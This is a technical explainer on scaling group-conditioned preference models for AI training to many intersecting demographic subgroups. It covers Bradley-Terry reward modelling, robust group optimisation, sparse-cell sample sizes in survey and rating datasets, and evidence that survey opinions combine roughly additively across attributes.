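# Scaling group-conditioned preference models to many intersecting subgroups

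## What a group-conditioned preference model is

A group-conditioned preference model predicts which of two AI responses people in a given group would prefer. Developers use preference models to train chatbots. Raters compare responses, a model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that the model scores highly. Most preference models predict the choice of an average rater. A group-conditioned model also takes the group as an input, so it can make different predictions for Nigerians and Japanese people, or for women over 65 and men under 30.

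Researchers have mostly built and tested group-conditioned preference models on a handful of groups, treating each group separately. But people belong to many groups at once. Each added characteristic, such as age, sex, religion or income, multiplies the number of combinations and leaves fewer people in each. Keeping a model accurate across so many combinations is an open problem, and work on it draws on survey statistics as well as machine learning.

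### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is the comparison: one person, the rater, reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. A reward model turns many comparisons into a scoring rule. It takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ as

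P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters. If one response scores 2.0 and the other 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the model predicts that 73% of raters will choose the first. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l is the one they rejected. If the two scores differ by 1.0, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when they chose the other.

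The formula treats disagreement as noise around a score that everyone shares. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer the short answer to some prompt and 30% always prefer the long one. The best a single reward model can do is predict a 70% chance that a rater prefers the short answer, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The right probability is 100% for the larger group and 0% for the smaller, so the prediction is wrong for both. Training a chatbot to raise its score then pushes it towards the short answer for every user.

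Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove the general version: the fitted preferences are an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data, and a group loses more the smaller and more distinctive it is. They also trained a single reward model on two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. With equal numbers in each group, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices correctly and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second two to one, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, and at ten to one it was 42%, worse than chance. The researchers deliberately gave the simulated raters contrasting preferences, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how much real groups lose.

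### Letting the score depend on the group

The remedy is to add the group, g, to the inputs:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, g) = σ(r(x, y₁, g) − r(x, y₂, g)).

In the example above, the score difference can now be large and positive for one group and large and negative for the other. Because the formula still depends on a difference, anything that g adds equally to both scores cancels out, so the group affects predictions only when it changes one response's score relative to the other's. Learning only that older raters give higher marks in general, for example, would not improve the model's predictions.

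A model can take g as input in several ways, which differ mostly in what a group must supply before the model can make predictions for it.

- A developer can train a separate reward model for each group, or give a shared network a separate output layer for each. Every group then needs enough comparisons of its own.
- The model can learn a vector (a short list of numbers) for each group and read it alongside the text. Groups with similar vectors get similar predictions, though each group still needs some data to place its vector.
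- A group can be a set of weights on a few shared reward functions. *PAL* (2024) describes individual users by weights on shared prototypes, and LoRe, a low-rank method, likewise learns weights on shared rewards.
- The model can read a few example judgements from the group, as in *Group Preference Optimization* (2023).
- The prompt can contain a description of the group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, attach the group's name or index to the prompt, and Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, do much the same to predict survey answers.

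A description is the easiest of these to produce, since anyone can write one for any combination of characteristics, including a combination that no rater in the data has. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) is an extreme example. For each question, a language model picks the relevant characteristics, and the method lists their combinations, filters out the implausible ones and generates perspectives for the rest. It uses no human opinion data for these combinations, so being able to produce a prediction for a group doesn't show that the prediction is right. The method also only approximates the groups' sizes, computing them from public statistics on each characteristic as if the characteristics were independent.

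Group conditioning also has a limit that more data cannot remove. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. If women over 65 split 70/30 on a prompt, r(x, y, g) averages them just as the single reward model averaged everyone. At best, it predicts what share of the group prefers a response.

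### Attributes, cells and interactions

An attribute is a characteristic such as age or religion, and its values are the categories it can take. A single-attribute group contains everyone who shares one value, such as all people over 65. An intersection, or cell, contains everyone who shares a combination of values on two or more attributes, such as women over 65. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) takes 169 two-attribute cells, including Asian Hindus, from Pew Research Center surveys.

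Single-attribute groups can overlap, because a 70-year-old woman belongs to both "women" and "people over 65". Cells defined on the same set of attributes do not overlap, and together they cover the population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that a weighted sum over groups reproduces the population's answers only when the groups are disjoint and include everyone.

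Whether a cell's preferences can be predicted from its attributes depends on how the attributes' effects combine. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models treat personas, but its definitions of additive structure and interaction also apply to preferences. Suppose 60% of all raters prefer response A, compared with 65% of women and 50% of people over 65. Women differ from the population average by +5 points and older people by −10. If preferences have additive structure, women over 65 differ by the sum, −5, so 55% of them prefer A. If the true figure is 48%, the remaining −7 points are the interaction, the part of the cell's preferences that the additive sum does not predict.

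Many audits of bias in language models report an intersectional effect whenever a cell lies farther from the reference than either of its attributes does alone. Rahul and colleagues show that additive effects can meet this criterion without any interaction. For example, if a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression, and these effects simply add, then Muslim women lie five points from the reference (the square root of 3² + 4²). On 150 synthetic datasets that contained no interactions, the criterion flagged an average of 66 of the 738 cells.

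Adding the departures for each attribute can count the same difference twice, because attributes are correlated in real populations. For example, most American Hindus are Asian, and much of what sets Hindus apart in a survey may also set Asians apart. A regression with one coefficient for each value of each attribute, and no terms for combinations, separates the contributions. Rahul and colleagues use such a regression to make their additive prediction.

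The other complication is the choice of scale. Suppose 90% of all people prefer A, as do 98% of each of two single-attribute groups. Adding both groups' 8-point differences to the overall 90% predicts 106% for their intersection, which is impossible. Adding the differences in reward scores instead, and converting the result to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, predicts 99.6%. The two scales nearly agree in the middle of the range, but near the ends a cell can show an interaction on one scale and none on the other. A claim that preferences are "additive" must therefore specify the scale.

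To say how far apart two groups are, or how far a prediction is from the truth, researchers often use total variation distance. For answer shares P and Q it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

summed over the possible answers y. It equals the smallest share of people who would have to change their answers for one distribution to match the other. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, give an example from a Pew question about worry over paying bills. In the population, 34% worry a lot, 40% a little and 26% not at all. Among people who earn $100,000 or more, the shares are 12%, 43% and 45%. The distance is 22%, so roughly one high earner in five would have to answer differently for the group to look like the country. With only two possible answers, as in a comparison, total variation is just the gap between two percentages.

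The distance needs to be computed separately for each group. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still predicts the overall 50/50 split exactly, so its overall total variation distance is zero, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

### What it means to generalise to more groups

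Claims that a method "generalises" to more groups or users can refer to tasks of very different difficulty. The easiest is predicting the preferences of new people in a subgroup that already has many raters. Chakraborty and colleagues do this by training on 30 simulated users from each group and testing on 10 others from the same group. The model has already been trained on the group's preferences, so the remaining risk is that the new people differ from the rest of their group.

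A cell with few people is harder to model. If twelve women over 65 from a small religious minority have supplied comparisons, their data are some evidence about the cell, but the twelve may be unrepresentative. A method then has to balance their data against data from related groups.

An unseen cell has no data of its own. For example, the training data may include women and people over 65, but no woman over 65. A prediction for her has to come from her attributes, assuming they combine in some regular way, or from what a language model has learned about such people from text. If interactions between attributes are small, good estimates for single attributes can predict the cell's preferences fairly well. But no amount of data on women and on older people will show how older women differ from the sum of the two effects, so predictions based on single attributes miss large interactions.

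Tests don't always separate these tasks. *Group Preference Optimization* adapts to withheld groups from only 15 or 20 examples, but each example summarises the answers of all the group's survey respondents, so the test limits the number of questions and not the number of people. Wu and Bodhwani recommend tests that withhold whole attribute combinations. A strict test of this kind must also remove the people with the withheld combination from the single-attribute groups in the training data. Otherwise, those groups' averages will still include these people's answers.

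Researchers have rarely applied well-known methods for group preferences to intersecting subgroups. The first four rows of the table below list training methods, and the last two list studies of how language models represent or simulate groups.

| Work | Groups tested | Crossed? | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 2 at a time | No | Comparisons by simulated raters |
| Ramesh and colleagues | 2 synthetic groups; 5 countries | No | Synthetic comparisons; comparisons made from survey answers |
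| *Group Preference Optimization* | 22 US demographic groups; 14 countries | No | Survey answers |
| Suh and colleagues | 22 US demographic groups | No | Survey answers |
| *Readable, Faithful, Used* | 169 cells | Yes, pairs | Survey answers |
| Rennard and Xypolopoulos | All groups with at least 20 respondents | Yes, pairs and triples | Survey answers |

Both studies with intersecting groups use opinion surveys rather than comparisons of AI responses. Applying their findings to preferences between AI responses therefore requires an extra assumption.

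### A method for a few known groups

Group Robust Preference Optimization, the 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues, shows what designs for a short list of separate groups take for granted. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, now more often refers to group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated training method in which the "group" is a batch of sampled answers.)

The method skips the separate reward model. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which expresses the reward through the language model itself: r(x, y) equals β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen starting copy, and β is a constant. The extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, so developers can train π on comparisons directly. Ramesh and colleagues add the group to the prompt and then change the goal. Instead of minimising the average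 loss over all comparisons, they minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over π of max over g of L(π, D_g),

where D_g is the set of comparisons from group g and L is the average penalty on it.

Each group carries a weight. At every step, the algorithm draws a group with probability proportional to the size of its dataset, takes one comparison from it, and raises the group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss on that comparison. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the language model in proportion to the group's weight. Both updates divide by the group's size, N_g, so a small group is drawn less often but has a larger effect on both updates each time. When the loss is convex, as it is when training only the last layer of the network, the gap between the model's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one provably shrinks in proportion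 to 1/√T after T steps.

Their test on real people's opinions used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions answered in many countries. It covered Nigeria (572 items), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The robust version, here with a squared loss, had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than the ordinary version. However, the comparisons were artificial, because the winner for each question was the country's most popular option and the loser was a random other one. An option with 51% support therefore produced the same training example as one with 95% support. The test measures whether a model can learn each country's most popular answer, but leaves out disagreement within each country.

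According to the paper, the method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. Improving performance for the worst group often lowers it on average or for the best group. The method also requires the groups to be known in advance.

The most important assumption for intersections, implicit in the notation, is that every group g has its own dataset D_g with enough comparisons to make its average loss meaningful. Five countries with at least 309 items each satisfy this. Several hundred cells, many with a handful of raters, would not. The highest loss could easily come from a cell whose few raters happened to be unusual, and dividing by a tiny N_g would make each of that cell's comparisons cause a large update. An unseen cell has no dataset and contributes no loss, so the worst case that the method guards against excludes it.

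## How few people stand behind each intersection

### Counting the cells

Opinion surveys reach more people than most preference datasets, but even a large survey has few respondents for each combination of several attributes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos use 15 waves, or rounds of questions, from Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing panel of American adults. Each wave has 2,524 to 10,221 respondents. They sort respondents by seven attributes: age (4 values), gender (2), race (6), income (5), political party (3), religion (5) and education (6).

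The attributes have 31 values between them, which gives 31 single-attribute groups. Age and gender together make 4 × 2 = 8 cells, age and race make 24, and the 21 possible pairs of attributes make 405 cells in total. Each respondent belongs to one cell for every pair, or 21 cells, so a wave of 10,221 people has an average of 10,221 × 21 ÷ 405, or about 530 people, in each cell. The table repeats the calculation for combinations of three or more attributes.

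| Attributes combined | Possible cells | Average people per cell, largest wave | Average people per cell, smallest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2,308 | 570 |
| 2 | 405 | 530 | 131 |
| 3 | 2,885 | 124 | 31 |
| 4 | 12,074 | 30 | 7 |
| 5 | 29,604 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 | 39,240 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 21,600 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The study reports the figures 31 and 405. The other figures in the table are calculated from the published numbers of values and respondents, assuming that everyone reported all seven attributes.

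With all seven attributes, most cells must be empty, because 10,221 people can occupy at most 10,221 of the 21,600 cells. Rennard and Xypolopoulos stop at three attributes and use only cells with at least 20 respondents. They list 1,355 triples, but by calculation that is the number of possible triples of the six attributes other than education, not the number that reached 20 respondents.

People are also spread unevenly across the cells. The average pair cell has at least 131 people, but a wave contains only roughly thirty Black Republicans. Dividing those thirty by gender and four age bands leaves an average of fewer than four people per cell. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measure how unusual a combination is by dividing its actual frequency by the frequency it would have if the two attributes were unrelated: P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]. The ratio is 0.14 for the rarest profiles, which include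 Black Republicans and Republican atheists, so these combinations are about one-seventh as common as they would be if the attributes were unrelated.

### Datasets of judgements about AI responses

Most datasets in which people judge AI responses are smaller than a Pew wave. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people recruited through an online platform to talk with 21 language models and score their responses. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings of whether a chatbot's replies were safe in conversations where people had tried to provoke it. DICES-350, the part of their data with the most balanced raters, contains 350 conversations. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, present Community Alignment, in which raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil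 and India choose among four responses. They also separately surveyed 3,000 people in each of these countries through the polling company YouGov.

| Dataset | Raters | Judgements | Attributes include | Size of a crossed cell (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 68,371 scored responses | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, country | About 2 Muslims aged 65 or over, if age and religion are unrelated |
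| DICES-350 | 104 after quality checks | 36,400 rated conversations | Age, gender, ethnicity | Average of 7 for age by ethnicity |
| Community Alignment | 3,603, including 2,215 in balanced subsets | 233,319 comparisons | Age, gender, ethnicity, country | Average of 9 in each country's balanced subset, for 6 age bands, 2 genders and 4 ethnic groups |
| YouGov survey | 15,000 | About 300,000 choices | Age, gender, education, region, race (US only) | About 30 per prompt, for a cell with 3% of a country's adults |

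PRISM records the most about each person, but half its raters are under 35, 65% are white and 59% have a university degree. Only 106 are 65 or over, 95 are Asian, 31 are Muslim and five are Hindu. The raters wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same responses. Kirk and colleagues found some clusters of near-identical prompts, but one, on whether God exists, had just seven religious and seven non-religious participants. They acknowledge that PRISM lacks the statistical power to test so many sparse combinations.

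For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues aimed to recruit 120 American raters, ten for each of the 12 combinations of three age groups and four ethnic groups. They describe this design as a simplified picture of the population, chosen partly to make recruitment easier. They recruited 123 people and removed 19 for poor-quality work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining pool had 49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people, instead of 40 of each. It also included 13 multiracial raters, who did not fit any of the four planned ethnic groups. The average combination of age and ethnic group had seven people, so splitting it by gender would leave three or four.

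Every DICES-350 rater judged all 350 conversations, so each conversation has 104 usable ratings, compared with three to five in most annotation projects. That is enough to estimate well how the whole pool divides on a conversation. But a cell of seven raters reflects only seven people's views, however many conversations they rate, and each person's ratings tend to be similar.

Community Alignment has many more raters, and the median rater made 67 comparisons. It has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same responses. But ten raters cannot cover the table's 48 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, even within one country. The YouGov survey has the most people per prompt, about 1,000 in each country, but only 60 prompts.

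The responses raters choose from can also limit what a dataset records about a group. Zhang and colleagues studied two contrasts in values: traditional versus secular-rational, and survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression. When a model generated four responses independently, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, averaged across the models. Asking a model to write four responses together that reflected diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Raters who prefer traditional responses cannot show it if all four options are secular, so recruiting more of these raters would not reveal that preference.

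To measure the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues kept PRISM's prompts and compared different sets of responses, each time having a language model choose the response closest to a given value. Fine-tuning on responses sampled independently from PRISM's 21 models changed little, with win rates against the original model close to chance. Fine-tuning on deliberately varied responses from a single model raised win rates to about 70–90%. Community Alignment uses varied responses for this reason. But the experiment had no human raters, so it doesn't show how many people a small group would need.

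### How far off a small cell can be

A cell's preference rate is the share of its members who prefer one response to another. If n randomly chosen members each make one choice, the standard error of the estimated rate is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n],

where p is the true rate. The standard error is the typical gap between the sample's rate and the true one. At p = 50%, where it is largest, it is 16 percentage points for 10 people, 9 for 30, 5 for 100 and 2.5 for 400. With 30 people, a 95% confidence interval extends about 18 points either side of the estimate. If 15 of 30 older women prefer a response, the rate among all older women could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

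Comparing two cells is harder because both estimates contain error. With n people in each and rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is √(0.5/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be about 2.80 times its standard error, a rule that Rennard and Xypolopoulos also use. For a 10-point gap, 2.80 × √(0.5/n) = 0.10, so each cell needs about 390 people. With 30 people in each, the smallest gap the test would usually detect is 36 points.

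Detecting interactions takes still more people. Testing whether the gap between women and men is the same among older and younger people involves four cells. With n people in each cell, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is √(1/n), so detecting a 10-point difference takes about 780 people per cell, or more than 3,100 in all.

Comparing a small cell with a very large group, whose rate is known almost exactly, still leaves the sampling error of the small cell. A cell of thirty people would need to differ from the large group by about 26 points for a test to detect the difference reliably. In the Pew surveys, the average distance between a single-attribute group and the population is about 4 points for gender and 9 for religion. A cell of thirty could differ from the population by several times that much without a significant result, so failing to find a difference is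 weak evidence that none exists.

All these calculations assume that the raters in a cell are a random sample of the people in it, but paid online raters are not. Kirk and colleagues point out that these workers tend to be younger, more educated and more comfortable online than the population. The older people in PRISM may therefore be unusual for their age, and the standard error does not include this bias.

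### Why thin cells spoil tests as well as training

A model trained on only a few people can learn their quirks. If 60% of a sample of thirty prefer short answers, a model fitted closely to them will predict 60% for the whole cell, even if the true rate is 50%. Test data from thirty other members of the cell would have similar sampling error. Two random samples of thirty from an evenly divided cell differ by about 10 points on average, so a model that perfectly reproduced one would seem about 10 points off when scored against the other.

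A perfect model would also get a non-zero error. For a survey question whose answers have true shares pᵢ, Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimate the expected total variation distance between the truth and a sample of n people as

E[TV] ≈ ½ √[2/(πn)] Σ √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

On a question with four equally popular answers, sampling error alone is about 0.15 for 20 respondents and 0.07 for 100. Even a model that predicted the true distribution of answers for a subgroup would therefore appear to misplace about 15% of the answers from a sample of 20. For two equally popular responses compared by 30 raters, the apparent error would be about 7 percentage points.

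Rennard and Xypolopoulos also measured this sampling-noise floor directly. They randomly split each cell with at least 40 respondents into two halves and calculated the distance between the halves' answers. Because both halves come from the same cell, any distance between them is noise. The average distance was 0.079 for cells defined by one attribute, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. The noise grows because each added attribute makes the cells smaller, even if opinions in the smaller cells are no harder to predict.

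Against the full cells, a perfect model would get errors of about 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07, half the split-half figures. The split-half figures are larger because each half has only half of the cell's people, and because the measurement compares two noisy samples instead of comparing one with the truth. Each of these differences multiplies the expected distance by √2. However, the split-half figures leave out cells with 20 to 39 respondents, where the noise is greater. An evaluation that includes those cells needs a floor calculated for each cell's size, which the formula above provides. In simulations, the formula was within 4% of the exact value for samples as small as 20.

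Sampling noise can make language models look worse at simulating rare groups than they are, because those groups have the fewest respondents. Earlier studies had predicted that models would do worst on people with unusual combinations of attributes, and in the raw Pew results, errors were highest for the rarest profiles. For Republican atheists, the raw error was 0.277, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute 0.099 of that to sampling noise. The remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical profiles. After they corrected every cell this way, typical profiles were slightly harder to predict than unusual ones (a rank correlation of 0.13).

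The correction is approximate because true error and noise don't simply add up to the measured distance. When a model's true error is large compared with the noise, subtracting all the expected noise removes too much, especially from the smallest cells, which could make rare profiles look easier to predict than they are. Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the analysis without the correction on cells with at least 100 respondents, and found almost no relationship between rarity and error (a correlation of 0.04). This is good evidence that the original pattern came mostly from noise. But the check excludes groups like the thirty Black Republicans, so it can't show that models predict the rarest groups equally well.

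Searching for the worst-served group makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 groups are each evenly divided between two responses, and a model correctly predicts 50% for every group. If each group is represented by a random sample of 30 raters, the largest apparent error will be about 25 points on average, by chance alone. A minimum sample size avoids some false alarms but leaves the model untested on the smallest groups.

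Overall scores don't solve this either. Using PRISM's American sample, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting panels of 100 randomly chosen people pick one language model for everyone. The population as a whole seemed to prefer the models chosen by all-white panels to those chosen by representative panels, but the white panels' choices were worse for people who weren't white.

### Oversampling, merging and reweighting

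The most direct remedy is to oversample small cells, recruiting more people from them than their share of the population. This adds real information, and DICES-350 tried a version of it. But filling each of its 12 planned cells with 390 people would have taken 4,680 raters rather than 120. Finding 390 members of a cell that contains 1% of the population would mean contacting about 39,000 people at random.

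Recruitment platforms sometimes have too few people from a group. When Kirk and colleagues recruited for PRISM, the platform's Asian category had only 32 fluent English speakers who lived in the country where they were born. The platform also reassigns places to other demographic groups if they take too long to fill, as places for people over 65 can. Oversampling therefore works best for groups that are rare in the population but easy to find on a recruitment platform.

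In machine learning, "oversampling" can also mean repeating existing examples during training. Repeating thirty people's choices ten times produces 300 records but leaves the sampling error unchanged, and the model may learn those people's quirks more thoroughly. Language models can generate new records instead, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that simulated people given two attributes mostly reflected only one of them.

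Merging categories makes each cell larger but ignores some differences between people. Suppose 48% of a small cell prefer response A, compared with 55% of a broader group. Sampling 30 people from the cell gives a standard error of 9 points. Sampling 300 from the broader group cuts that to about 3, but the estimate will be about 7 points too high on average. Together, the bias and random error give a typical error of 7.6 points, slightly better than 9. Recruiting more people from the cell would reduce its error, but recruiting more from the broader group would never remove the bias. If the true gap were 15 points instead of 7, merging would be clearly worse.

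Broad categories can also be misleading about whom they contain. Kirk and colleagues grouped countries into regions to get larger samples, but 94% of their Middle Eastern participants were from Israel, and everyone in "Northern America" outside the United States was Canadian. Their "Other" ethnic category included both Indigenous people and people who identified as Middle Eastern or Arab, two groups that were small in the sample but otherwise have little in common. A preference estimate for such a category may not describe any of the groups in it.

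Early work on intersectionality also gives a reason to object to merging. Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the term in 1989, discussed a case that Black women brought against General Motors. The court considered sex and race separately, and rejected the sex discrimination claim because the company had hired women, although those women were white. Merging Black women with all women in a preference dataset can hide Black women's preferences in the same way, since white women will usually supply most of the data.

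Reweighting keeps the categories separate and changes how much each person counts. If a group makes up 2% of the raters but 6% of the population, each of its members gets a weight of three. This can correct the overall average, but it adds no information about the group itself. Unequal weights also make estimates noisier, because a few heavily weighted people have more influence. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size,

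n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is each person's weight. In the Pew data, weighting reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0 on average. At that rate, thirty respondents are worth only 15 to 17 equally weighted ones, and the standard error of a preference rate rises from 9 points to 12 or 13.

Another way to match the population is to discard people from overrepresented cells. Kirk and colleagues tried this with PRISM's British and American samples, which the recruitment platform had matched to a simplified census on age, ethnicity and gender separately, but not on their combinations. The researchers calculated how many people each combination should have in a sample of 300, then drew that number at random, or took everyone if there were too few. The target for Black women aged 18 to 24 was 0.83 of a person, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to draw. The procedure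 reduced the samples to 243 British and 230 American participants, and some groups were still off by as much as 7 percentage points. The researchers also note that the smaller samples may be less representative on characteristics they did not match, such as income or political affiliation.

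## How much preferences differ by attribute, by intersection and by individual

Intersectional subgroups with few members are less of a problem if their members' preferences can be predicted well from single attributes. That depends on how much of the variation in preferences comes from single attributes, from their intersections and from individuals.

### Four sources of variation

Take one prompt and two responses, A and B, and record a 1 for each rater who chooses A and a 0 for each who chooses B. The records vary for four reasons:

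- Single attributes: women may choose A more often than men, whatever their age.
- Interactions: women over 65 may choose A more or less often than the separate effects of age and sex predict.
- Individuals: two women over 65 may simply have different tastes.
- Noise: the same woman may choose differently if someone asks her again, perhaps because she has no strong preference.

The four parts add up exactly. Let y be the recorded choice, pᵢ the probability that person i chooses A, m the average of pᵢ in that person's cell, and a the best additive prediction of m (the one with the smallest squared error across the population). Then

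Var(y) = Var(a) + Var(m − a) + E[(pᵢ − m)²] + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)],

with the terms in the same order as the list. Each rewards a different kind of model.

| Source of variation | Data that reveal it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Single attributes | Choices by anyone who shares the attribute | Additive models, which share data across cells |
| Interactions | Choices by people in the cell, or in cells that resemble it | Extra terms or separate models for cells |
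| Individuals | Several choices by the same person | Models of individual users or of preference types |
| Noise | Repeated answers to the same question | Nothing, since it limits every model's accuracy |

Individual differences and noise are hard to tell apart. Suppose 75% of a subgroup choose A. Either three-quarters of its members always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or every member has a 75% chance of choosing A each time. With one answer per person, the data look the same. Asking everyone twice would separate the two cases, because all members would repeat their answer in the first but only 62.5% would in the second (0.75² + 0.25²).

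### An additive example and a crossed one

Suppose age and sex divide a population into four cells of equal size, and 50% of people prefer A. In the additive example, women are 10 points above the average and older people are 15 points above it, so 50 + 10 + 15 = 75% of older women prefer A. In the crossed example, most older women and younger men prefer A, while most younger women and older men prefer B.

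| Group | Prefer A, additive example | Prefer A, crossed example |
|---|---|---|
| Older women | 75% | 80% |
| Younger women | 45% | 20% |
| Older men | 55% | 20% |
| Younger men | 25% | 80% |
| All women | 60% | 50% |
| All older people | 65% | 50% |

In the crossed example, every group defined by one attribute is at 50%, including men and younger people. An additive model therefore predicts 50% for all four cells and is wrong by 30 points in each, however much data it has on women or older people. Adding one term for the combination of age and sex would fix all four predictions.

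The contrast is sharper when the training data omit a subgroup, such as older women. In the additive example, younger women are 20 points above younger men, and older men are 30 points above younger men. Adding both differences to the younger men's 25% gives 75%, which is correct. In the crossed example, both differences are −60 points, so the same method gives 80 − 60 − 60 = −40%, which is impossible. Adding differences in reward scores instead gives a valid percentage, 1.5%, but the true figure is 80%.

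When half of all people prefer A, the variance of individual choices is 0.25. In the additive example, single attributes account for all the variance between cells, which is 0.10² + 0.15² = 0.0325, or 13% of the total. In the crossed example, interactions account for all of it, which is 0.30² = 0.09, or 36% of the total. The remaining 87% and 64% is variation among people in the same cell. Most disagreement can therefore be within groups even when the groups differ by tens of percentage points.

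### Real survey groups are close to additive

Real preferences could resemble either example. In the largest test so far, Rennard and Xypolopoulos used the Pew surveys to check how real people's opinions combine before studying language models.

Racial groups differ from the overall population by an average of 8 percentage points in total variation distance and political parties by 7, which is more than gender groups but less than religious groups. The ranking depends on the topic. Religion has the largest effect in most survey waves, but race has the largest effect in waves on crime and the economy, and party does only in waves on politics.

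The additivity test uses each group's departures from the population, which are the group's answer shares minus the population's. For high earners on the question about paying bills, for example, the departures are −22, +2 and +20 points. For every two-attribute cell with at least 100 respondents, the test compared two predictions of the cell's departures. One was the sum of the departures of its two single-attribute groups. The other was the departures of whichever of those groups matched the cell better. The better prediction was the one with the higher cosine similarity to the cell's actual departures. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers match in pattern, regardless of their size.

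The sum won 44.4% of 236,752 contests, each for one cell and one question. Even if preferences were perfectly additive, the sum would lose some contests, because it carries the noise of both groups' estimates, while the single-attribute side always uses the better of two candidates and so has two chances to match the sampling noise. To find the best attainable score, Rennard and Xypolopoulos created artificial cells that were exactly additive, drew samples of the real sizes from them, and ran the same contest. The sum won 49.3%. With at least 200 respondents per cell, the sum won 47.8% of contests for real people and 52.5% for the artificial cells.

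They attribute the remaining gap of about five points to noise. But the 49.3% ceiling already allows for sampling noise, and the gap hardly narrowed in the larger cells (from 4.9 to 4.7 points). Small real departures from additivity could explain part of the gap.

They also calculated how much weight each attribute needs. For each cell, they found the numbers α and β that made

α × (first group's departures) + β × (second group's departures)

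as close as possible to the cell's own departures. Perfect additivity gives weights of 1 and 1, and a cell that followed only one of its attributes would give 1 and 0. The median weights were 0.95 and 0.95. Individual cells scatter widely around these values, partly because of sampling noise, so the medians describe the typical cell and not every cell.

Neither test would reliably detect a crossed pattern. In the crossed example, the single-attribute groups don't depart from the population, so there is nothing to add or weight. The researchers also made a more informative comparison, between each cell's squared distance from the population (the sum of its squared departures) and that of the additive prediction. After correction for noise, the average excess over the prediction was −0.0008 (95% interval −0.0011 to −0.0006). In the crossed example, it would be 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The slight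 shortfall and the weights just below 1 would both be expected if simple addition counts some differences twice because attributes are correlated.

Large positive and negative interactions can cancel out and leave an average near zero, so the most useful check is how well adding the single-attribute departures predicts the cells' answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated the single-attribute groups' answers from a random half of the respondents, added the departures, and compared the result with the cells' answers in the other half. The average distance was 0.106, compared with 0.134 between two halves of the same cell. Adding up the broad groups therefore predicted a cell's answers better than a half-sized sample of the cell did. An error-free prediction would still have been about 0.095 away (0.134/√2), and sampling error in the single-attribute groups could explain the rest. The remaining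 gap is also consistent with interactions of a few percentage points, but it is too small for widespread interactions like those in the crossed example.

### Why additive groups still grow more distinctive

In the same surveys, groups differ more from the population as their members share more attributes. The average squared distance from the population was 0.0082 for groups with one attribute, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three. From one attribute to three, squared distance grew by a factor of 2.5, and unsquared distance by about 1.6. Squared distance grew for every set of three attributes, by factors of 2.1 to 4.6.

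Adding the effects of separate attributes can make intersections more distinctive, so growing distinctiveness doesn't by itself show that intersections have preferences of their own. In the additive example, the single-attribute groups are 10 or 15 points from the average, and the mean of the squared distances is 162.5. The four cells are 25, 5, 5 and 25 points from the average, and the mean is double that, at 325. Older men are closer to the population average than either men or older people, because their two departures partly cancel, but older women and younger men are far enough from it to outweigh this.

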